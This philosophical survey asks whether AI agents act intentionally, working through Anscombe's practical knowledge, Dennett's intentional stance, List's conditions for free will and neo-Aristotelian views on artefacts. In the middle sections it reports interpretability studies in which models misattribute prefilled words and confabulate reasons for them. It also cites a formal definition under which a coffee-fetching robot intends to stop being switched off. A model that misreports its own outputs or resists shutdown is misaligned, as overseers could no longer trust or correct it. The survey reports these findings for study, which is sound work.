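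The comparison with a list has limits. If the man is putting margarine in his basket, he doesn't know that he is buying butter, whatever he has written down. Like the list, a thermostat's dial sets a standard: if the dial is at 20 degrees and the room is at 15, the fault is with the heating. So practical knowledge must involve more than a standard that behaviour is supposed to meet. For Anscombe, it also involves the agent's grasp of the order of means and ends.

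In "Deviant Formal Causation" (2011), Sarah Paul raises a problem about side effects. People often know without observation that they are bringing about something they don't intend. The man who pumps for his wages, for example, may know that he is poisoning the household. If knowledge gives an action its form, it is unclear why the poisoning isn't part of what he intentionally does. An Anscombean can answer that the poisoning plays no part in his order of means and ends, since he would pump in the same way if the water were clean. But this answer depends on what his ends are, and the causal theorist thinks ends are desires and intentions that cause the pumping.

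### Lavin on actions in progress

Like Breidenbach, Douglas Lavin thinks the causal theory goes wrong by dividing an action into a mental cause and a bodily movement. He calls this the decompositional approach (*Über das Problem des Handelns*, 2013). This approach treats the agent's own view of what she is doing as one ingredient, separate from what happens in the world. Lavin thinks this leads philosophers to focus on completed actions and neglect actions in progress.

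A woman halfway across a road is crossing it, although she has not yet crossed it and never will if a shout makes her turn back. Her steps so far might be the same as those of someone going only to the traffic island. To know which she is doing, we have to know where she is headed, and she normally knows that without checking. Lavin concludes that her walk is itself an exercise of her practical reason, rather than the effect of separate reasoning.

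Lavin's main aim is to show that this Aristotelian alternative exists, and it does seem to be a real alternative, though it doesn't refute the causal view. Kieran Setiya's version of the causal view, in which a desire keeps guiding the movement towards its object, also applies to actions in progress and can explain why the woman is already crossing when she is only halfway. Cases of failure also give the causal view some support. If her legs suddenly give way, her intention to cross may remain after the movement has stopped, which suggests that the intention and the movement were separate all along. Lavin can reply that what is left over when an action fails needn't have been an ingredient of the action when it was going well.

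### The cat that can't say what it is doing

Anscombe allows that animals have intentions. She notes that if we ask why a cat is crouching and slinking along, the natural answer is that it is stalking a bird. We give this answer even though the cat can't express any knowledge of what it is doing. Its crouching is a means to getting close to the bird, so an observer can describe the order of means and ends in its behavior.

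But she denies that the cat expresses an intention by crouching. A cat has no equivalent of a person's saying "I'm going to catch that bird" before doing anything about it. She compares calling the cat's movements an expression of intention to calling a car's stalling an expression of its being about to stop.

Philosophers influenced by Anscombe and Aristotle disagree about how far animal action resembles human action. Sebastian Rödl holds that intentional action is essentially self-conscious, which presumably excludes cats. Matthew Boyle and Douglas Lavin, in "Goodness and Desire" (2010), accept that animals pursue goals but hold that rational creatures do so in a different way, guided by their own view of what their ends require. Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that dolphins have reasons for what they do, although they can't state them.

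All of them can agree that the cat is after the bird, but they disagree about whether a human hunter does the same thing as the cat and also knows about it, or whether the hunter's knowledge makes it a different kind of activity. Anscombe's remarks are compatible with either view, but they count against using practical knowledge as a test that every creature with intentions must pass.

### The carbon copier and the batter

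The condition may be too strong even for human beings. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He can't see the lower sheets and isn't at all confident that the writing is coming through. Davidson claimed that if all ten copies are legible, the man is certainly making them intentionally, even though he doesn't know he is making them.

Several Anscombeans deny that the man makes ten copies intentionally. *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter 2022) reports that Michael Thompson compares the man's pressing down to buying a lottery ticket. Will Small compares him to an untrained runner who sets out to run a mile in four minutes and might succeed, but only by luck. An Anscombean could also say that an ordinary person making copies would check the bottom sheet and start again if it was blank. In that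 case, he knows from the beginning that he is making ten copies, just as someone can know they are writing a book that may take several drafts.

Shepherd and Carter think Davidson chose the wrong example, because the copier has too little control over the result. They suggest the baseball player Albert Pujols, who in 2003 got a hit in 35.9% of his official attempts, when the major-league average was 26.3%. He got 212 hits that season through years of practice and superb control of the bat, and it is hard to believe that none of them were intentional. But even when Pujols correctly believed he was getting a hit, he usually didn't know it, because he could so easily have been wrong.

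Shepherd and Carter argue that intentional action is compatible with a greater risk of failure than knowledge is. If someone knows something, they couldn't easily have been mistaken, but people often do things intentionally that they could easily have failed to do. Their examples include everyday ones, such as a woman who tries to crack eggs without any white or yolk running down the side of the bowl, and often fails.

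An Anscombean could reply that this standard of safety applies to the detective's observational knowledge, not to the shopper's practical knowledge. Shepherd and Carter don't think this helps, and they seem to be right, because even practical knowledge has to be true. Pujols might have had the same view of what he was doing when he missed as when he succeeded, and when he missed, that view would have been false.

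Another reply is that Pujols intentionally swings in order to get a hit, and knows that he is doing so, but doesn't intentionally get the hit. This saves the condition but rejects something most baseball fans would say without hesitation. In a 2019 book on *Intention*, Schwenkler instead concedes that the condition has exceptions but insists that they are very unusual, which the egg example makes doubtful.

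All these cases meet a weaker condition, that an agent must know what he is doing under some description. The copier knows that he is writing, and Pujols knows that he is swinging. Davidson himself accepted this condition, though he allowed that all the copier may know about the copies is that he is trying to make them. Under this condition, a machine wouldn't have to know whether its payment had gone through to act intentionally, but it would have to know something about what it was doing.

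### The omelette and the fire

In *Where lies the grail?*, Hasselberger and Lott (2023) build on Anscombe to explain what AI systems lack. They argue that when people do something intelligently, they know what they are doing, roughly how it is going and why it is worth doing now. A man who keeps making an excellent omelette while his kitchen burns down has the skill but lacks this wider understanding of his situation.

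Hasselberger and Lott call the omelette-maker's skill "efficient task-completion" and contrast it with "intelligent engagement in activity", which includes judging when and why to do something at all. A guest at a dinner party can truthfully say "I'm teaching kindergarten" with no children in the room. People always have many activities of this kind under way, such as bringing up a child or learning the piano, and they judge what to do next in light of them. Someone who decides that this is a good afternoon to take their grandmother for a walk draws on their sense of how the walk fits into a whole life.

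Hasselberger and Lott say that systems like AlphaZero perform tasks but don't engage in activities, because an activity in their sense is part of an unfolding life. AlphaZero taught itself to play Go and chess better than any human, but it would keep playing while the building that housed its servers burned down. Developers couldn't fix this by adding more skills, since something would still have to judge which skill the situation called for.

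The best answer begins with the limits Hasselberger and Lott set on their own argument. They take no stand on whether a machine could have this kind of intelligence, and they say that a machine's inner workings don't matter as long as it can do the same sort of intelligent things. AlphaZero can't respond to a fire because it receives no information about fires. But if the booking agent opened the traveller's calendar and found that the meeting in Lisbon had been cancelled, it could stop and ask whether to go on. A general system that reliably did this sort of thing would have much of what the omelette-maker lacks.

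They also describe what it takes to act well, which requires more than acting intentionally. The man in the burning kitchen is being extremely foolish, but he is still making an omelette on purpose. If he stopped to think, he could say why he was beating the eggs. So even a machine with no sense of what matters in a life as a whole might do particular things intentionally.

The remaining part of Hasselberger and Lott's argument is that people value things as parts of the lives they are leading. The booking agent may weigh the traveller's meeting against the price of a ticket, but neither matters as part of a life the agent itself is leading. Good judgment on someone else's behalf wouldn't give a machine values in that sense. But their omelette-maker example suggests that a machine may not need such values to act intentionally.

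Zhang and Varshney take a stricter view in *Conceptualizing Agency*. They argue that "Why?" is a question people ask one another, and that because machines aren't conscious and can't recognise anyone else as a fellow subject, they only simulate giving reasons. But they assume without argument that machines aren't conscious. Their condition would also exclude Anscombe's cat, which can't give reasons. They are more convincing about the people who use these systems. An artist who asks an AI tool to shade a drawing may be unable to say why the shading looks as it does, and so loses some practical knowledge of his own work.

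### Injected thoughts

A language model can easily answer "Why?", but its answer, like the booking agent's printed reason for rejecting a flight, may be unrelated to the real cause. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoids this problem by changing a model's internal state and then asking the model about it. The AI company Anthropic first released the study in October 2025.

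As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a prompt asked about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that roughly stands for bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

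With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected concept and correctly named it on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released models Lindsey tested, including Opus 4.1, reported one. The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. Injecting concepts also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

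Later studies support parts of this result. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that open models could also detect injections without false alarms, and that this ability came from the later stages of training. After the first stage, Gemma 3 could not detect injections and reported one about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. Detecting an injection and naming it also relied on largely different mechanisms. In a much smaller model, however, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found no sign of real detection, because injections made the model more inclined to say yes to every question, including whether humans can breathe underwater.

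Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense, because the model's reports are about something a researcher did to it. The closest human case is the man who saw a face at the window and jumped. He knows without observation what startled him, but this isn't knowledge of anything he is doing for a reason.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to Anscombe's question. The researcher asks a model to read a sentence and say what word comes to mind, but fills in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The researcher then asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. Models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

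Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having said it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept made the model disown the word less often than injecting a random one did. Injecting the matching concept after the word had appeared had no such effect. So the model seems to consult a trace, formed before it saw the word, of what it was going to say.

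This is more than guessing from the output, but the model's answer still works like the detective's record. It compares an earlier state with a word on the page, and it is right if the two match for the right reason. In the altered trials they matched, but the researcher had typed the word in, so the model's earlier state hadn't produced it. The trials show that the model can claim a word as intended when its own processing had no part in producing it. They don't show that the model never has practical knowledge, since people can also be fooled about what they have done.

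Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how such a comparison works in the open model Llama 3.1. When they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, it tended to choose the same food each time, which suggests that it had selected a topic before writing its first word. When the researchers began its answer with a different food, such as haggis, and later asked whether someone had done so, it often answered correctly.

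They then replaced the network's stored record of the request with the record of a request about haggis. The model stopped reporting that someone else had begun its answer, and the same swap worked for all five topics they tried. It worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when prompted.

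The pumping man, by contrast, is supposed to know that he is filling the tank the whole time he is doing it, and this knowledge is supposed to organise what he does. But the difference may be less sharp than it looks. The record that Llama used also seems to hold the topic it had selected, so its report may draw on the same state that shaped its answer. A person who has been sawing absent-mindedly may likewise need a moment to recall what the plank is for.

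Other open models do much worse at recognising their own words. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten of them Lindsey's question in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* and found that, on average, the models claimed to have intended 25.3% of the replies that someone else had begun for them.

### Swapped words and shopping lists

In these experiments, someone asks the model about itself. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested what models do when nobody asks. While each of 19 open models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" in the model's answers with an odd word such as "canoe" or "rowboat". The models became less certain about what came next after each swap, so the change affected their processing. But fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned that a word had been substituted. Most replies became incoherent, and some models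 treated the odd word as their own joke or slip. One wrote "Rowboat", then apologised and said it had meant to say "That's all!"

When asked for the capital of Australia, one model whose answer had begun with "canoe" wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to "Canberra". This reply is more interesting from Anscombe's point of view than the others because the model treated the mismatch as a mistake in what it had written, just as the shopper who finds margarine in his bag treats it as a mistake in what he bought. But correcting an error isn't enough for practical knowledge, since a thermostat does that too. Cetoli's models were also fairly small, and most of them had to answer without reasoning first.

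The booking agent is a better test, because its work has several steps. Suppose it first writes down a plan to find the cheapest fare that lands before noon. The plan then guides its searches, and if it buys a ticket for a flight that lands at one o'clock, the mistake is in the purchase rather than in the plan. Lindsey wouldn't count reading the plan as introspection, because the plan is part of the system's own output. But that doesn't rule out practical knowledge, since a shopper can know what he is doing while reading from a list.

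An experimenter could change "noon" to "three o'clock" in the plan halfway through and ask the system why it was choosing each flight. If its choices and explanations changed together, they would have a common source, as a person's do when practical knowledge guides their action. A causal theorist would call that source an intention, but an Anscombean would still ask whether the system understood the search as a means to getting someone to Lisbon. If only the explanations changed, the system would be explaining its choices by a plan that had played no part in them.

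## The functional view of agency

Philosophers who hold the functional view think the booking agent acts intentionally if it flexibly pursues the goal of getting someone to Lisbon, using information about fares and arrival times. They do not ask, as Anscombe's followers do, whether it understands its search as a means to that goal. On the functional view, the agent can be made of nerve cells or circuits, and it does not need a body.

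Causal theorists would add that the right inner states must cause each action. Daniel Dennett, whose work has shaped most versions of the functional view, starts instead with how people predict behaviour.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. When we take the physical stance, we work from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. When we take the design stance, we ignore its makeup and assume it will behave as designed. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance to predict what it will do.

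When we take the intentional stance toward a system, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and needs, and predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs then need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

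A cat that wants to catch a bird and sees the bird look up ought to freeze. An AI booking agent that has to find a flight landing before noon, and reads that a flight lands at 1 p.m., ought to reject it. We can correctly predict both actions without knowing anything about the cat's neurons or the agent's network.

Dennett thinks the strategy works on most mammals, and also on clams, chess computers and thermostats. An electrician once told him that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to the ground, and used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He thinks there is no further question whether a machine that meets this standard really has beliefs.

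### Real patterns

Dennett calls belief a "perfectly objective phenomenon", though his view can sound as if beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. He holds that people can detect beliefs only by taking the intentional stance.

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. An Earthling hears a woman on the phone to her husband, who is coming home with his boss and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian could reach the same prediction only through a vast calculation, so the Earthling's success would look like a miracle to it. The husband might take a different road or stop at a different shop and still arrive with a bottle. Dennett concludes that a purely physical description misses patterns that persist through such changes.

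Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that a pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every data point, even if nobody has noticed that description. His example is six frames of dots made by a program that prints ten dots, then ten blanks, and so on, with varying amounts of random noise. We can describe a frame with little noise as stripes with a few exceptions, which takes far less space than listing every dot, but if there is enough noise, no shorter description is available.

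Dennett also compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but it helps to explain when the chair will tip over. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but explains nothing.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this amounts to and proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could translate its physical states into that pattern. Someone with a long enough codebook could read a game of chess into the ripples on a pond, but the test excludes such interpretations because the codebook would have to contain the whole game.

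### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses the intentional stance as evidence of agency and not as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. If we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, List argues, we have good reason to think it is one. He proposes three conditions for free will: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Only the first concerns intentional agency itself, but he argues that explaining something as an agent also commits us to its having alternatives.

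An intentional agent must pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or rankings of such states. Critics object that a language model only learns to produce likely text. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that beliefs may help a model predict text, just as an accurate picture of the world helps people plan a journey. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark have also found states inside language models that encode where places are and when events happened.

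The condition of alternative possibilities requires that several courses of action be open to the system. When we explain why the booking agent chose the ten o'clock flight, we assume it could have chosen another. Helen Steward would object that the state of a digital computer fixes what it does next. List replies that this is true only at the level of its circuits. If we describe the system by its goal and the fares it has read, several choices remain possible, and he thinks this level of description is the one that matters for agency.

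Steward could answer that the description merely leaves something out. Saying that there is a coin under a cup leaves both heads and tails possible, but the coin has already landed one way. List's alternatives therefore won't satisfy anyone who thinks action requires openness in Steward's sense, though they do capture what we assume when we explain a choice by the chooser's reasons.

Causal control requires that the system's intentional states make the difference to what it does. In List's example, he raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. He wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and he would still have raised it in similar circumstances with the same intention. We can apply both tests to the booking agent. It should accept the one o'clock flight if the traveller changes the deadline to three o'clock, and still reject it under the old deadline if the airline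 rearranges its page.

This condition also helps answer Wong's objection that behaviour alone can't distinguish a cat from a radio-controlled puppet. We can predict the puppet's movements by attributing aims to it, but the states that make a difference to those movements belong to the person controlling it.

List sets out criteria for agency but doesn't claim that any current system meets all of them. He thinks a system can meet them even if it acts only when someone prompts it, and compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time.

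### Agency by degrees

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung argues that agency varies along five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system has a little of it if it keeps seeking or maintaining some state despite disturbances, and more if it works out the value of possible outcomes before choosing. Autonomy depends on whether a system starts its own activity and how much it learns for itself. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to steps that bring benefits only later, and a system has more of it the further ahead it can plan.

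Dung calls the fifth dimension intentionality, meaning the ability to act for reasons. A system has this ability if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Its beliefs must change with new evidence and be separate enough from its motives to combine with different motives. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without being able to reflect on them.

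Dung describes cats as highly autonomous and expects all mammals to plan at least a little. The rest of this comparison applies Dung's definitions to the three running examples:

| Dimension | Cat | Thermostat | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Clear | Barely any | Clear within its task |
| Autonomy | High | Runs unprompted but learns nothing | Learned a lot in training but waits for a request |
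| Efficacy | High | Controls the heating without help | High if it can pay without approval |
| Planning | Some | None | Some |
| Intentionality | Doubtful | None | Uncertain |

These profiles are more informative than a single verdict, and they explain why people disagree about the booking agent. But they leave open whether it acts intentionally. That depends almost entirely on the fifth dimension, where the cat and the booking agent are both hard to judge.

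Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, also treats agency as a matter of degree. Longin argues that no AI system is an agent on Davidson's narrow notion, because none has intentional states that arise from the system itself. On a broad notion, an agent need only be distinct from its surroundings and actively regulate its interactions with them according to goals or norms. Longin thinks AI systems in general meet that standard, so neither notion can distinguish a sophisticated robot from simple diagnostic software.

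Between the two, Longin places systems with what Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly call a minimal theory of mind. Such a system can link another agent's movements to a goal and track where that agent last encountered an object. A small child may show this ability by expecting someone to look for a toy where that person left it, even though it has since been moved. Longin thought systems would need a special design to do this. But Ward (2025) reports in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that language models have sometimes outperformed people on tests of understanding other minds, though their results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

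Longin's middle level is useful for comparing systems, but it is a strange requirement for agency. A spider could walk across a room to reach a fly without ever keeping track of what another creature had seen.

### A formal definition of intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) mathematically define the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be at least as good for the agent, so it would lose its reason for the act.

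Suppose that an agent can press a button that opens a door and rings a bell. The open door is worth 10 to the agent, the ringing bell is worth 0, and the act of pressing is itself worth −1. Pressing then has a total value of 10 + 0 − 1 = 9, and not pressing has a value of 0, so the agent presses. If the door were sure to open anyway, not pressing would be worth 10 and pressing would still be worth 9, so the agent wouldn't press. The agent therefore intends to open the door. If the bell were sure to ring anyway, neither value would change, and the agent would still press. It therefore doesn't intend to ring the bell, even if it knows that the bell will ring.

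Agents often have more than one reason for acting. If the button opens two doors, each worth 10, pressing is worth 19. If only one door were sure to open anyway, not pressing would be worth 10 and the agent would still press, so the simple definition implies that it intends to open neither. Ward and colleagues therefore consider sets of outcomes together. If both doors were sure to open, not pressing would be worth 20, so the agent intends to open both. To keep the bell out of the set, they require that the set contain nothing unnecessary.

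In the full definition, the agent follows a policy π, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. It intends a set of outcomes Y, in a set of circumstances W, if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}|W}\Big]$$

and no smaller choice of Y or W would do. The left side is the value the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the value it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances W, the outcomes Y were fixed as they would have been under π. The restriction to certain circumstances excludes luck. For instance, a spy who signals to lure submarines into a minefield doesn't intend the result on an occasion when the signal never arrives and a submarine wanders in by chance.

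Under the definition, as for Anscombe, the man who pumps poisoned water only for his wages doesn't intend to poison the household, because he would still pump for his wages if the household were sure to be poisoned anyway. The definition also counts the means to an end as intended. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, and if it has to stop someone from switching it off first, it intends that too.

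Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention behind an act, not intentional action itself. The distinction matters for Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. If he were sure to lose the weight anyway, he would have no reason to let go. So if we treat the loosening of his hands as a choice, the definition implies that he intended to drop the man. We can avoid this mistake only if we already know that his hands slipped from nerves.

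The definition also has trouble with backup reasons, as Löhrer and Sehon's test did. If Larry goes to the barber's for a haircut but also buys the cream soda that was his backup reason, he would lose his reason to go only if he were sure to get both without going. The definition therefore implies that he went to get both.

Because it is hard to find out what an AI system believes, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which involves fixing an outcome and checking whether the system changes what it does. They show that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best policy, however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They also tested GPT-4 this way. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming,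 it recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get the user medical help.

Another trial shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the same test, the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may have changed more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may have revealed what the text was about, or made avoiding harm more important to the model than being helpful.

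### The thermostat objection

A thermostat passes the behavioural test. If a fire warms the room, the thermostat leaves the boiler off, so it seems to intend the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that the test is more suitable for systems that more closely resemble rational agents. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs of a modest sort. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a principle that excludes thermostats but includes cats.

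In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a unity condition, under which we should explain behavior by beliefs and desires only if they unite movements that no single mechanism covers. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical mechanism covers all these movements and nothing else, but we can unite them by supposing that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. By contrast, one simple mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing to the explanation.

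The condition also distinguishes the booking agent from a script. A script that always clicks the same three buttons has a simple mechanical explanation. The booking agent might search an airline's site, try another site if the first is down, or ask the traveller about a nearby airport. These steps have little in common except that each helps find a suitable flight.

List's reply is similar, but he also excludes simple chess computers, which Dennett includes. A rule that assigns a next move to each position on the board explains the computer's play without mentioning choice. But that rule might be enormous, and someone who wanted to beat the computer would do better to think about what it was trying to capture. The disagreement shows that "the best explanation" depends partly on how much we value simplicity and prediction.

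Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, object that artificial systems behave rationally only within the domain for which people designed them. Asking what a chess program wants doesn't help us predict anything about it outside chess. The objection is fair for chess programs but applies less to current AI agents, which can switch from booking flights to fixing software. Ward holds that a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly across many environments in pursuit of coherent goals. By that standard, the ability to handle such different tasks counts in favour of an AI system's agency, but it counts against the system if irrelevant details in a prompt change its behaviour.

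### Whether usefulness to an observer is enough

Talking about a system's aims can be useful even when it has none. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, credited it with understanding and sympathy. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that greater fluency could strengthen this tendency without making it more justified. They conclude from their overview of the research that there is "no strong evidence" that language models and other AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them.

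They rightly ask for evidence that doesn't depend on how natural the conversation feels, because a fluent answer doesn't show that a model has goals. But they describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like, whereas Dennett thought that a system is a believer if the strategy works well enough on it. They therefore rely on a stronger notion of intentionality than his, and someone who accepts Dennett's account could agree with all their evidence and still reject their conclusion.

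Defenders of the functional view can also test predictions instead of relying on casual impressions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted highly capable models' answers to many differently worded questions about the same case. This is much better evidence than a user's feeling that a chatbot understands them, because the prediction could easily have failed, and it was much less accurate for weaker models.

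Language models still raise difficulties that cats don't. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and models often respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. If the booking agent treated the whole task as fiction, we could predict its behaviour from the beliefs of the character it was playing. We would then have to decide whether the pattern belonged to the system or only to the character.

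The objection that usefulness isn't a fact about the system is strong against anyone who defines agency by what a particular observer finds useful. It is weaker against Dennett's real patterns, which exist whether or not anyone uses them, and weaker still against List, who treats successful explanation only as evidence of agency. But List must then say which facts make a system an agent. He answers that its states must represent the world, set its goals and affect what it does, which brings him close to the causal view.

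### Searle and derived intentionality

The words on a shopping list are about butter only because people use them that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality and contrast it with the intentionality of a thought about butter, which seems to need no interpreter. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers have only the derived kind. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers seem fluent to people outside, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that following a program can't by itself produce understanding.

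If Searle is right, the booking agent doesn't believe that a flight lands at one o'clock. Its symbols are about flights only for the people who wrote the airline's page and those who read the results. Keshet makes the same point by comparing a language model to a thermometer.

A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The whole-system reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese, but it doesn't explain how the system would come to understand anything. List similarly holds that an AI agent is the whole system and not the computer that runs it.

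Searle thought mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby respond that the way living things meet the conditions for agency may be only one of several. This is a fair reason to keep an open mind, though it doesn't show that any machine meets those conditions in another way.

Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a neural network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the state of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed. Nobody had assigned meanings to these internal states the way people assign meanings to the marks on a thermometer. The states also guided what the network did, so they were more than a pattern that researchers could read into it.

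Searle could still say that the network has no idea that it is playing a game. Freire and colleagues point out that a match between internal states and the world doesn't prove that a model represents the world as people do. Jumbly Grindrod argues that such a match can give a model's words meaning. Freire and colleagues reply that even if Grindrod is right, it wouldn't follow that the model has a mind. But for the functional view, the match matters mainly because it can guide behaviour, and the Othello experiment supports that more limited claim.

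Critics make a similar objection about goals, which is that the booking agent looks for a morning flight only because the traveller asked for one. Defenders of the functional view can reply, as causal theorists do, that a cat's hunger moves the cat even though it came from evolution. Dung adds that an account of agency shouldn't exclude a system because of its origin.

A goal can guide someone's intentional action even if another person chose it. For example, a human assistant who books a flight for an employer still books it intentionally. But the assistant has their own reasons for doing what the employer wants, such as keeping the job. A non-human booking agent also gets its goal from someone else, and it is much less clear that it has any such reasons.

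## Whether an artefact can have ends of its own

Many neo-Aristotelians, who apply Aristotle's ideas about form and purpose to present-day questions, think that no machine could have ends of its own, however well it booked flights. Different writers supply different parts of the case, which comes to this:

1. An intentional action flows from the agent's own ends.
2. Only a substance with an intrinsic form has ends of its own.
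3. An artefact has no intrinsic form. It is an arrangement of parts, and its end comes from its maker.
4. Therefore, no artefact acts intentionally.

The conclusion applies to the thermostat, the warehouse robot and the booking agent, however well they perform. It doesn't apply to the cat, because a cat is a substance and nobody made it.

### The vine and the hammock

Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, explains intrinsic form with the example of Tarzan tying living lianas into a hammock. The vines still tend to sink roots into the ground, draw up water and climb towards the canopy, but they have no tendency to stay in the shape of a hammock, so Tarzan has to keep retying and pruning them.

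Feser compares a living vine with a hammock that Tarzan makes from vines. The source of the vine's characteristic changes is inside it, while the hammock depends on Tarzan. Reaching the light is therefore the vine's own end, whereas the hammock's end of holding a sleeper comes from Tarzan. The vine also has powers that can't be reduced to those of its cells and molecules, but the hammock has none beyond those of the vines and what Tarzan's intention to sleep in it adds. Feser calls the vine's form substantial and the hammock's accidental. On this view, computers are like the hammock, and their ends derive from people, as the meanings of written words do.

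The difference in upkeep is observable, but Feser's claim that the computer's powers reduce to those of its parts, while the vine's do not, is more doubtful. No transistor can find a cheap flight, just as no single cell can climb a tree. If an explanation can include how the parts are arranged, biologists can explain much of how the vine climbs. If it can't, the computer's powers don't reduce to those of its parts either. Feser needs a standard on which only the computer's powers reduce, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't assume from the start that the computer and the vine are different sorts of thing.

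Feser also says that a vine has no mental properties of any kind. So having ends of one's own can't be enough for intentional action, but the argument against machines only requires that it be necessary.

### What holds a sugar glider together

David Oderberg, in a chapter of Simpson, Koons and Teh's *Neo-Aristotelian Perspectives on Contemporary Science*, argues that something must explain why an organism's features belong together. The sugar glider, a small marsupial, has a pouch and a gliding membrane. Either feature can occur without the other, since flying squirrels have only the membrane and kangaroos only the pouch. Yet in the sugar glider both serve the life of one animal. Oderberg attributes this to the animal's single substantial form, which makes it the kind of thing it is.

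A biologist would explain the combination by the animal's ancestry and development. Oderberg thinks this would leave a question about unity that only philosophical reflection can answer, because biologists can't discover form. Biological findings therefore can't refute the theory, but the theory is also awkward to apply to machines. If experiments can't detect a form, they can't show that a machine lacks one, and we have to go by outward signs.

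The main sign is that an organism acts on itself for its own good, by feeding, repairing and developing itself. Oderberg calls this immanent causation. It begins and ends in the agent and serves the agent's "own purpose", meaning one whose fulfilment is good for the agent. The organism needn't have chosen this purpose. Even human beings don't choose every part of the goal of flourishing, and Oderberg says "the goal is there, however we got it".

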